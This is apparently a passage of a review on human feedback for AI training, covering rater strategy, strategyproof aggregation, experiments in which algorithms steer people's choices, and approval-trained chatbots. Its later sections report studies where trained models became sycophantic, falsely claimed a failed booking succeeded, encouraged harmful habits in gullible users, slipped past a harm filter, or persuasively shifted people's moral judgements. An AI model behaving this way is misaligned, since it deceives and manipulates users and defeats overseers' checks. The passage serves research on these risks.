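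Suppose route A has picked up two coins in three moves, for a score of −1, but has gone the wrong way, so its best possible finish adds 40. Route B has picked up no coins and has a score of −3, but its best finish adds 46. Route A has the higher score so far, but route B has less regret because it can still reach 43, against 39 for A. If people choose by regret and the algorithm treats their choices as based on score, it will infer their preferences incorrectly.

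The team tried to influence people's choices in three ways. It showed each route's score or regret next to the route, taught people to calculate one of the two and had them practise with corrections, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choice by score, the team asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage choice by regret, it asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the intended rule.

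| Influence | Intended rule | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
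| Reworded question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing participants the quantity worked well for both rules, even though nobody told them to use it. But a developer can show it only if she already knows what every outcome is worth, and then she doesn't need raters. Training participants is more practical. It had a large effect on choice by score and a small effect on choice by regret, which people already tended towards. The effect of regret training did not carry over to a new game, where participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on the simpler score rule.

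Rewording the question to encourage people to judge by score had a modest effect, and rewording it to encourage them to judge by regret had none. In a version of the game that included chance, a question designed to encourage a third rule did not significantly increase its use and moved people towards regret instead. Developers can't assume they know which way a change in wording will move the answers.

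The training and rewording groups had only nine or ten people each. The trained participants also answered a different question from the control group. Those who had learned to use the score were asked which path had the highest score so far, which has a correct answer and is hardly about preference. The different wording may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of training.

When people followed the rule more closely, the algorithm usually learned the game's point values better. The score-so-far rule was an exception. Training made people follow it much more closely, but the algorithm still learned poorly from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, because quite different point values can be consistent with the same comparisons of scores.

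### Whether the preferences themselves stay the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Some of their data supports this. When they asked trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for score so far. The second group largely followed a rule they only partly agreed with, so they seem to have kept their own opinion and answered as instructed.

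The team also considers whether training simply taught people more about the game. If so, their choices should have fitted both rules better, but each group's choices fitted the rule it had learned. This is a reasonable answer, though it does not show that preferences stayed fixed, because a real shift in preference towards one rule would produce the same pattern.

The experiments' main weakness is that they gave preferences little chance to change. The experimenters invented the "preferences" as point values, taught them to everyone, and screened out people who had not understood them. Someone who has just learned that a coin is worth 1 will still know this after a lesson on regret. It is less clear what would stay fixed if a rater were judging whether a chatbot's criticism was tactful. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters often form opinions on such matters on the spot. If they do, the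 wording of the question helps to shape those opinions.

Training could also have a lasting effect on what raters prefer. A rater who spends six weeks learning to reward brief answers may come to find long ones irritating at home. Her ratings would then be sincere but induced. To test for this, researchers could ask trained raters the neutral question some weeks later, about outputs they care about. If their choices had returned to what they were before training, the training would have changed only how they expressed their preferences.

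### Raters who exaggerate

The people described so far wanted the learner to succeed, or did as the experimenters asked. But raters may have their own ideas about what a model should be like. According to studies by Treiman and colleagues, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, people often respond differently when they believe their answers will shape a learning system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm.

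Suppose three raters rate from 0 to 10 how critical a chatbot should be of job application letters, and the developer uses the average. Their true views are 2, 5 and 8, which average 5. The third rater wants the result as close to 8 as possible, so she reports 10. This raises the average to 5.67, closer to her true view.

If the developer uses the median, the middle value, the result stays at 5 whether she reports 8 or 10. She can change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from what she wants, so she gains nothing by misreporting. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever do better by misreporting. The median is strategyproof when people are choosing a single number and each wants the result to be as close as possible to the number she prefers. This works because the median ignores how far out the extreme views are, so it would still be 5 if the third rater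 sincerely wanted 10.

Raters who can only pick the better of two answers can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who slightly prefers answer A, with a preference gap of 1, picks it 73% of the time. If she picks it 95% of the time, the fitted gap rises to about 2.9, and her mild preference counts almost three times as much.

A rater can also help her favourite answer by ranking its rival lower than she really would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that when raters differ in ways that the data does not record, standard preference learning in effect uses a Borda count, a voting rule that can reward misreporting. With three options, a voter's favourite gets two points, her second choice one and her last choice none. Suppose three raters rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. Answer B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who favour A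 falsely put B last, B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how much damage this can do. In one of their examples, with names added here for the features, answer A scores 0.5 for tact and 0.5 for detail, and answer B scores 0.75 for tact and 0 for detail. One rater cares only about tact and the other only about detail. If both are honest, A has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75, so training favours A. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes tact, her reported value for A falls to 0. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so training favours B. She then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the other rater gets nothing.

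Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group as a whole. In their construction, the rater claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, to pull the model away from what the others want.

This result shows what is possible, not what raters usually do. Among a thousand raters, one rater's exaggeration from 8 to 10 would move the average by only 0.002, so the incentive is small. It is much stronger when a company relies on a few specialists or when a large group agrees to exaggerate.

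### The cost of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can remove raters' incentive to misreport their preferences and otherwise work as well as before. With k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the average value that the best model would provide. The guarantee therefore gets worse as the number of raters grows, and more data does not help.

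The proof uses a classic result from voting theory. A voting rule that never rewards misreporting must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for most voters. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite style of answer, worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine, and a compromise style is worth 0.9 to all of them. A method that follows one rater picks her favourite, which has an average value of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the compromise.

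The developer could pick one rater at random and follow her report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this method, called *random dictatorship*, as its main example of a strategyproof rule. Each rater's report matters only if she is picked, so she has no reason to misreport. This is fairer than always following the same person, but the average in the example is still 0.1. Other researchers have proposed paying raters so that honesty is in their interest, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

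Their own proposal, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up a little strategyproofness and adds an assumption. It has four steps.

1. Estimate separately, from each rater's comparisons, how much weight she puts on each feature.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median across raters, one feature at a time, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model that does best if the least favourable of these medians is the true one.

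The assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently, so it can always add tact without losing detail. The example with answers A and B violates this assumption, because the model can add tact there only by giving up detail. Where the assumption holds, each feature can be settled separately, and raters have little to gain by lying about one feature to influence another. But many of the hard choices in training a chatbot are trade-offs, such as the one between caution and usefulness.

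The remaining incentive to misreport shrinks as raters supply more data. Its bound is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling n halves the bound. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the whole range of models that training might produce, because a false report could lead to any of them.

There is a cost in accuracy even if everyone is honest. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most

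√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average and shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from errors in estimating each rater's weights and grows with the number of raters. With 4 features and 100 raters, the first term is 0.2, and each rater would have to make a million comparisons to bring the second down to 0.2. The guarantee is an upper limit on the shortfall, which could be far smaller, but nobody could rely on it with realistic amounts of data.

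The first term also shrinks only if the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as more raters join. If a minority cares intensely about a feature and the majority is mildly opposed, the median reflects the majority's preference however many raters there are. For example, a few disabled users who depend on a particular layout would lose out to a majority who find it slightly ugly.

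These methods also don't protect against induced responses. Suppose months of praise from the chatbot have made all three raters in the earlier example want one point less criticism, so their true views are now 1, 4 and 7. If they report these views honestly, both the average and the median fall from 5 to 4. The median falls too because it limits the influence of one unusual report, and here all three reports have dropped by a point.

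### When strategic feedback is more informative

Strategyproof methods are designed to make people report exactly what they think. This can be wasteful when the person is a teacher, because the learner may get more information from a signal she chooses for its effect than from a sincere one.

Suppose the job applicant considers an answer good if it is worth at least 7 out of 10. The chatbot's answers are usually worth 2, and then it produces one worth 6. If she rated sincerely, she would give them all a thumbs-down, and the chatbot wouldn't learn which was better. Giving the 6 a thumbs-up shows the chatbot how to improve. Once its answers are usually worth 6, she can give those a thumbs-down and save the thumbs-up for an 8.

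This works if the chatbot treats a thumbs-up as meaning "better than usual". If it treats a thumbs-up as meaning "good", it will stop improving once its answers are worth 6. A reward model trained on her ratings from both periods would do no better, because her opposite ratings of answers worth 6 would cancel out. To interpret her ratings, the developer would have to record which version of the chatbot she was used to when she gave them.

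Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that take account of a trainer's teaching strategy, including what she means when she gives no feedback. Suppose a trainer rewards 90% of correct actions and punishes only 10% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong and she does nothing, the probability that it was wrong is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. With a trainer who punishes 90% of mistakes and rewards only 10% of correct actions, the same silence means that the action was probably right. A learner that mistakes one trainer for the other will draw the opposite conclusion from her silence, and one that ignores silence will lose information from both.

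People also adapt their behaviour when they want a learner to understand it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus doing* that participants performed a task differently when teaching it than when simply doing it. A cook teaching a recipe might hold up the spoon before adding the salt, which doesn't change the soup but shows the learner that the amount matters.

Learners also think about why they are being praised. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe experiments by Meyer in which people took praise as a good sign if they believed the teacher did not know their ability. If they believed the teacher did know it, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because praising an easy success suggests that the teacher expects little of them.

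The exaggerating rater also chooses her signal for its effect, but a cleverer learner does not solve the problem. If the developer worked out that she always adds 2 to her true score and subtracted 2, she would have a reason to add 4. A teacher wants the learner to work out what she means, so she benefits from using a consistent code and has no reason to change it once the learner understands it. The exaggerator benefits only while the developer takes her scores at face value. Strategic feedback is therefore worth decoding when the rater and the developer want the same result. Otherwise, limiting each rater's influence is safer, though this means ignoring some people who sincerely feel strongly.

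## Machines that shift people's choices and judgements

A rater who exaggerates is trying to influence a machine, but a machine can also change people's behaviour by choosing what they see or earn. Computer programs have made people favour one of two equally rewarding buttons, see more sadness in a set of faces and judge moral questions differently.

Three effects are easy to confuse in such experiments. A participant may be following a reward, for example by pressing a button because it has been paying out. She may be copying advice by repeating the answer a machine has just given. Or her response function may have changed, so that she judges differently even with no reward to earn and no advice to copy. A lasting change of this kind matters most for human feedback, because it would also affect how she judges other outputs and other systems.

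### A listener who said "mm-hmm"

The early experiments used a human listener. In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds*, Greenspoon (1955) tested whether a murmur could work as a reward. People said whatever words came to mind. After every plural noun, the listener said "mm-hmm" to some of them, "huh-uh" to others, and neither to the rest. According to EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning*, "mm-hmm" more than doubled the number of plural nouns, while "huh-uh" reduced it.

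Greenspoon interviewed the speakers afterwards and left out anyone who had noticed the link between the murmur and the plurals, so the conditioning seemed automatic. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, an early follow-up, describes his speakers as unable to report the murmur or the change in their speech. Later experimenters questioned people more closely and mostly found the opposite. In *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, for example, only people who had noticed the link changed what they said.

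A short interview can fail to detect a half-correct theory. Suppose a listener murmurs "mm-hmm" after plural nouns. A speaker says "rubies", hears the murmur and decides that the listener likes jewels. She goes on to "diamonds" and "pearls", gets more approval, and later says truthfully that she knew nothing about plurals, although she was consciously following a strategy. But a correlation between noticing the murmurs and changing one's speech does not prove that noticing came first, because someone whose speech has already shifted hears more murmurs and has more chances to notice them.

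A speaker who notices that the listener murmurs after plural nouns, and uses more of them to oblige, is responding strategically, while one who uses more without noticing the murmur is giving an induced response. In both cases, the speaker is responding to a social reward while the listener supplies it, and may have no lasting preference for plural nouns.

### Twenty-five rewards for each button

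Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to see how far the timing of rewards can bias choices. A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each choice only whether the button she pressed has paid. Competitors try to steer her towards one button, the target, by submitting *reward schedules*, which set the trials on which each button will pay if pressed. Each button must have exactly 25 paying trials, so a competitor cannot make the target pay on more trials than the other button. The schedule that gets people to press the target most often wins.

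This is possible because participants never find out about the rewards they miss. Suppose a participant is 90% likely to press the target on half of the trials and 50% likely on the other half, and the designer can tell which is which. If the designer puts all the rewards for both buttons on the 90% trials, the participant will collect on average 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards and only 2.5 of the other button's. Since she presses the target about 70 times and the other button about 30 times, the target will seem to give a reward 32% of the time and the other button 8%.

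About 6 × 10^46 schedules obey the rule. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two ways of choosing among them. *Choice architecture* relies on psychological rules of thumb, such as the strength of first impressions. *Choice engineering* uses a mathematical model of people to search for the best schedule.

They illustrated the difference with Q-learning, a standard model of learning from reward. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of how well each button pays and usually presses the one with the higher estimate. After each press, it updates the estimate for that button:

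new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

If the estimate is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.6, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.4. The estimate for the other button does not change, so a few unrewarded tries early on can keep the learner away from a button for a long time.

In simulations, a rule-of-thumb schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other button's last got Q-learners to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64%, and one that also reacted to the learner's choices reached 70%. But when Dan and Loewenstein optimised the schedules for a different model of choice, the results fell to 53% and 52%, which suggests that optimising for the wrong model of people can work less well than using a rule of thumb.

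### A program trained against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a neural network to people's behaviour instead of choosing a theory of learning in advance. Their method for the two-button game had three steps.

1. **Fit a model of people.** The team trained a network on the choices and rewards of 484 earlier players until it could predict a player's next choice. The network keeps a running summary of what has happened to the player so far.
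2. **Train a second program against the model.** This program assigns the rewards and earns a point whenever the simulated player presses the target. It improves by trial and error over many simulated games, while the model of people stays fixed.
3. **Test the program on new people.** During a real game, the network updates its summary after each choice, and the program uses the summary to assign the next rewards.

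Training the program directly on people would have taken far too many games, but the model needs only records of ordinary play, which often exist already. The team applied the method to three tasks, with new participants in each test.

| Task | What the program controlled | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, 100 choices | Which trials paid | 25 rewards per button | 157 people pressed the target 70% of the time |
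| Press a key or hold back, 350 trials | The order of the signals | 90% "press" signals, 10% "hold back" | 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game, 10 rounds | How much money to return | A share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | Against 209 people, the program earned more than a partner that repaid at random |

In the two-button game, the program got its simulated players to choose the target button 76% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the program used up the other button's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to press it. Occasional rewards were then enough to keep the player on the target, so the program could save some for when the player strayed. Some simulated players tended to try the other button once, get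 nothing and return to the target, so the program put the other button's reward on the trial just after they tried it.

The program depended on an accurate model of people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version against Q-learners and tested it on the network fitted to human players, which made the target choice only 58% of the time. When they tested the version trained on human data against Q-learners, the Q-learners made the target choice only 55% of the time.

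In the second task, the program could only choose the order of the signals, with no information about how a participant was doing. It moved more of the "hold back" signals towards the end, when people made more mistakes. It did not put them all there, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert. The increase of about two errors is small, although the analysis left out people who made 32 or more errors and so covers only fairly careful participants. The effect is closer to an exploited error than to a learned preference, because the program took advantage of existing lapses in attention.

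In each round of the trust game, a participant received 20 units of money and could send some to the program. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the program returned a share. If she sent 10 units, the program received 30, and returning a third of that would leave both sides with 20. People generally sent more after a generous repayment, so a program trained to maximise its own earnings repaid well at first, then returned less, and returned nothing in the last round. The team used the same method to train another version to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible. With 155 people, this version left a smaller gap than either the earnings-maximising program or random repayment.

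*Learning to Lie* (2025) applied a similar approach to teams with an AI member. It modelled how the influence that people give their teammates changes over time, then used the models to train an AI that damaged the teams' decisions.

The people in the two-button game had sensible reasons to prefer the target, given the rewards they had seen, and how they learned from rewards may not have changed at all. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their model of that learning process fixed while training the program, and the program succeeded by controlling what went into the process. The researchers did not test whether people still favoured the target after the game.

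### The winning schedule

The competition tested 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem designed the winning program and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). People pressed the program's target button 69.8% of the time. This figure combines two nearly identical versions, tested on 262 people in total, and both beat every other entry.

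This program was choice architecture by the competition's definitions, because it was based on the qualitative idea that people like regular patterns. The target button gave a reward on every second press at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth, so a participant who stayed with it could keep discovering a new rhythm. If she tried the other button, the pattern stopped until she had committed to the target again. The program put the other button's rewards on trials when she expected a reward from the target, or left them until the end.

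Sticking to the pattern cost participants money. They collected 25.4 rewards on average, about what they would have earned by pressing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the buttons collected 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

The result does not prove that people valued the pattern itself, because the program also hid the other button's rewards, which made the target seem more rewarding. Based on the published averages, participants got roughly 19 rewards from the target and 6 or 7 from the other button. About 27% of target presses were therefore rewarded, compared with 21% for the other button, so someone who compared only reward rates would also have preferred the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a liking for patterns from other motives, such as wanting control or disliking risk. A clearer test would compare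 regular and irregular rewards at the same experienced rate.

A university news summary by Technion UK (2025) instead names a schedule based on the CATIE model as the most effective. In that model, people explore, fall into habits, follow trends, and react to what came after similar sequences in the past. The summary probably refers to the competition's separate track for schedules fixed in advance. The leading fixed schedule trailed the better version of the pattern program by an estimated 3 to 8 percentage points.

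These results favour models in which people respond to sequences over models in which they only track average payoffs. A network fitted to human data and a hand-made program based on patterns both reached about 70% under the same rule of 25 rewards per button, though in separate experiments. Both reacted to each participant's choices, which probably helped but was not enough on its own, because the pattern program also beat other entries that reacted to choices. Mathematical models have therefore not yet shown a clear advantage over a good psychological idea.

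### Judgements that moved towards a biased AI

AI systems can shift people's judgements without rewarding them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which the AI systems mostly just gave their own answers.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

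The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the pictures are hard to learn from, a network can improve its predictions by leaning towards the more common answer. In the extreme case, where 53% of the labels are "sad" and none depends on the picture, its best strategy is to always answer "sad". The network did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels with a 3-point bias. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same bias, the network did not amplify it.

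Another 50 people then did 150 baseline trials of the task alone, followed by 300 with the network. In each of those 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they took its advice and switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also shifted, even though they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that set. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to 56.3%, a large effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials.

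For comparison, 50 other people saw answers from human participants. They switched only 11% of the time when their partner disagreed, and their first answers did not change significantly (50.6% at baseline and 51.5% afterwards). However, the human partners were less biased than the AI, having chosen "more sad" only about 55% of the time.

| Whose answers people saw | What people were told | "More sad" first answers in the last block |
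|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 54.6% |

People learned more from the AI than from a human partner, partly because its answers were more biased and partly because they believed it was an AI. A human partner who was equally biased and equally trusted might have had a similar effect.

In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points. People's own estimates went from 0.6 points too high at baseline to 2.7 points too high, a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only this algorithm for longer, and their bias reached 5 points and was still growing. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased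 one, although the two had affected them about equally.

In the first two experiments the AI was still taking part, so people may have been anticipating its next answer. The third experiment removed the AI before the final test. One hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. Half then saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 85% of which showed White men. The other half saw abstract patterns. When everyone repeated the task without AI images, the share of choices that were White men rose from 32% to 38% in the first group and went from 28% to 27% in the second. The difference between the groups' changes was 0.46 standard deviations.

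The shift thus remained without the AI, at least for a short time. Glickman and Sharot did not test people again later, and they leave open how long the effect lasts. Participants may also have treated the pictures as evidence about who works in finance. Their judgements would still have changed, but the change might disappear as soon as they learned that the pictures were unrepresentative.

### After a conversation with a language model

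Studies from 2026 have measured people's judgements before and after they talked to chatbots. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise people who faced real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job far from a partner. Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire each time. For the second dilemma only, some talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed text written by the same models. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

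Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, when nobody used a chatbot, perhaps because it faded with time or because the new dilemma brought other considerations to mind. The controls had also read AI-written text, so the shift seems to depend on something about the conversation, such as which points the chatbot emphasized or what people wrote in reply.

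A chatbot instructed to persuade can have a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot moved their ratings in the intended direction by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, whether it argued for stricter or more lenient standards. Two weeks later, the effects were 1.0 to 2.1 standard deviations. The control conversations did not change people's ratings.

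Repeated rating alone cannot easily explain the change, because judgements moved in both directions, as they did in the brain-recording experiment on liking faces. Participants were unaware of the persuasive chatbot's purpose and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The change did not extend to how much punishment they thought people deserved, so it may have been limited to the judgements they had discussed. The effect was larger after two weeks, but standardised effects also grow when people's changes become more alike, so opinions may not have moved further.

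### Which changes lasted

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gives a reason to retest people weeks later. A brief shift is hard to distinguish from public compliance, in which people change their answers to avoid conflict or gain a reward but keep their original opinion. The experiments differ greatly on this point.

| Experiment | Effect shown | Tested after the influence had stopped? |
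|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns (Greenspoon) | Following a social reward | No lasting preference shown |
| Two buttons (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Following a reward | No |
| Pattern program (Shani-Narkiss and colleagues) | Following a reward, perhaps with a liking for patterns | No |
| Switching to the AI's answer (Glickman and Sharot) | Copying advice | No |
| First answers about faces and dots (Glickman and Sharot) | Learned bias | No, the AI was still taking part |
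| Financial managers (Glickman and Sharot) | Changed judgement | Yes, immediately afterwards |
| Dilemmas (Rahman and colleagues) | Temporary change in priorities | Yes, almost gone by the next task |
| Moral scenarios (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*) | Lasting change in judgement | Yes, still present after two weeks |

Only the moral-scenario study provides evidence of a lasting change, and it is one small study of a chatbot that was told to persuade. People can also change for the better, like the job applicant who learned from her rejections, but moral scenarios have no agreed answers for checking whether someone's judgement has improved. The dot experiment has correct answers, but it did not test whether the improvement lasted.

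None of these experiments used the participants' later ratings to train the AI that had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot came closest, but they trained their network on one group and tested its influence on another.

It also matters whether an AI's influence makes people rate that AI more highly. A shift towards seeing sad faces would not by itself raise a chatbot's ratings. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a more relevant 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and also increased their trust in the AI and preference for it. Higher trust could raise later ratings, but people may also have liked flattery from the start.

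## Language models trained on approval

Chatbot companies train their models on people's reactions, and many of those people have used earlier versions of the same chatbot. When a model learns to win approval, it may be exploiting a weakness people already had, or it may have changed them. An existing weakness is the better explanation in almost every known case, but none of the studies of these cases followed raters over time to look for a change.

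### How training amplifies what raters favour

Training on approval makes a model more likely to produce whatever raises its score. An answer may score well because it is useful, because raters miss its mistakes, or because it agrees with them. Researchers have studied agreement the most. They call it *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by affirming a false belief or praising a weak letter.

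Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the effect mathematically. If training works ideally, it changes the share of each possible answer in proportion to this product:

old share × e^(strength × reward)

The strength is how hard training pushes for reward, compared with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model praises the job applicant's weak letter in 20% of its answers and criticises it in the rest, and the reward model scores praise one point higher. At a strength of 1, praise gets a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and criticism keeps its weight of 0.8, so praise rises to 0.54/1.34, or 40%, of answers. At a strength of 3, it rises to 83%.

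Training of this kind can only amplify answers that the model already gives. If the model praises the letter once in 1,000 answers, training at a strength of 3 raises that share to 2%. If the developers repeat the training twice more, starting from the new model each time, the share rises to 29% and then 89%.

Training can make sycophantic answers more common even when they score lower on average than critical ones. Suppose criticism always scores 1, while nine in ten answers that praise the user score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 4. Praise averages 0.4. At a training strength of 0.3 it becomes rarer, but at a strength of 1 it becomes more common, because the few charming answers receive much more weight. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall after light training and rise after more of the same training.

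In this analysis, training amplifies a bias but does not create one, so the bias must come from the ratings. In their computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief higher than correcting it, and that this gap shifted the trained model's behaviour in every setup they tried. The reward is fixed, so the mathematics does not cover raters who change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise treat changes in the rater's state as a separate problem from sycophancy.

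### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the full feedback-training loop with language models simulating the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps.

1. The chatbot talks with many simulated users.
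2. A language model that takes the user's perspective rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each number.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training method called KTO, which needs only good and bad examples, makes answers of the first kind more likely and answers of the second kind less likely.

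The team tried this in four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it, even when it involved drugs, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
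| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic, since booking tools don't always fail and most people who talk about an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. The team therefore reran the therapy conversations with only a small share of "gameable" users, who gave high ratings for harmful support. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained model also gave different advice to two users whose descriptions differed only in character traits. The targeting still appeared when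 the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

The selection step may help explain how so few users had such a large effect. Only the top 6.25% of conversations qualified as thumbs-up examples, so if the gameable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples.

Two remedies gave disappointing results. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round hardly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, it stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this behaviour.

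Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. Safety training improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer. When the team had a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

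### What simulated users leave out

Williams and colleagues call what they found *feedback gaming*. They distinguish it from tampering, in which a system changes people's preferences or values, and say their chatbot is better described as exploiting a flaw in the users' feedback.

Training changes the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, but not the simulated user's. The same conversation therefore gets the same ratings in the last round as in the first, and praise from the chatbot can't make the user rate praise more highly in later conversations.

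The advice conversations come closest to an induced response. A user who followed the harmful advice had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot's later answers higher. But the experimenters built this effect into the simulation, and the effect ended with the conversation.

Fixed users also can't learn to protect themselves. If a chatbot falsely tells a real traveller that her flight is booked, she will eventually find out and may trust the chatbot less. A simulation without this kind of learning could overstate the danger as well as understate it.

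The short time span is another limitation. Training can reward a chatbot for changing someone's standards only if it includes ratings the person gives after the change. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. Standards could also shift without any such reward, if developers trained each new version on ratings from people who had grown used to praise from the previous version. Testing this would require people whose standards can change.

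A newer simulation has the same gap. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over an audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Another model then checked the texts for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation, which became more common in nine of ten comparisons even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The other model's posts contained less disinformation after training.

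El and Zou also tested one trained model on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Misrepresentation can't explain much of this advantage, because the share of descriptions containing it rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Training had apparently made the descriptions more appealing in other ways, which may have been harmless.

### Human raters with three or ten minutes

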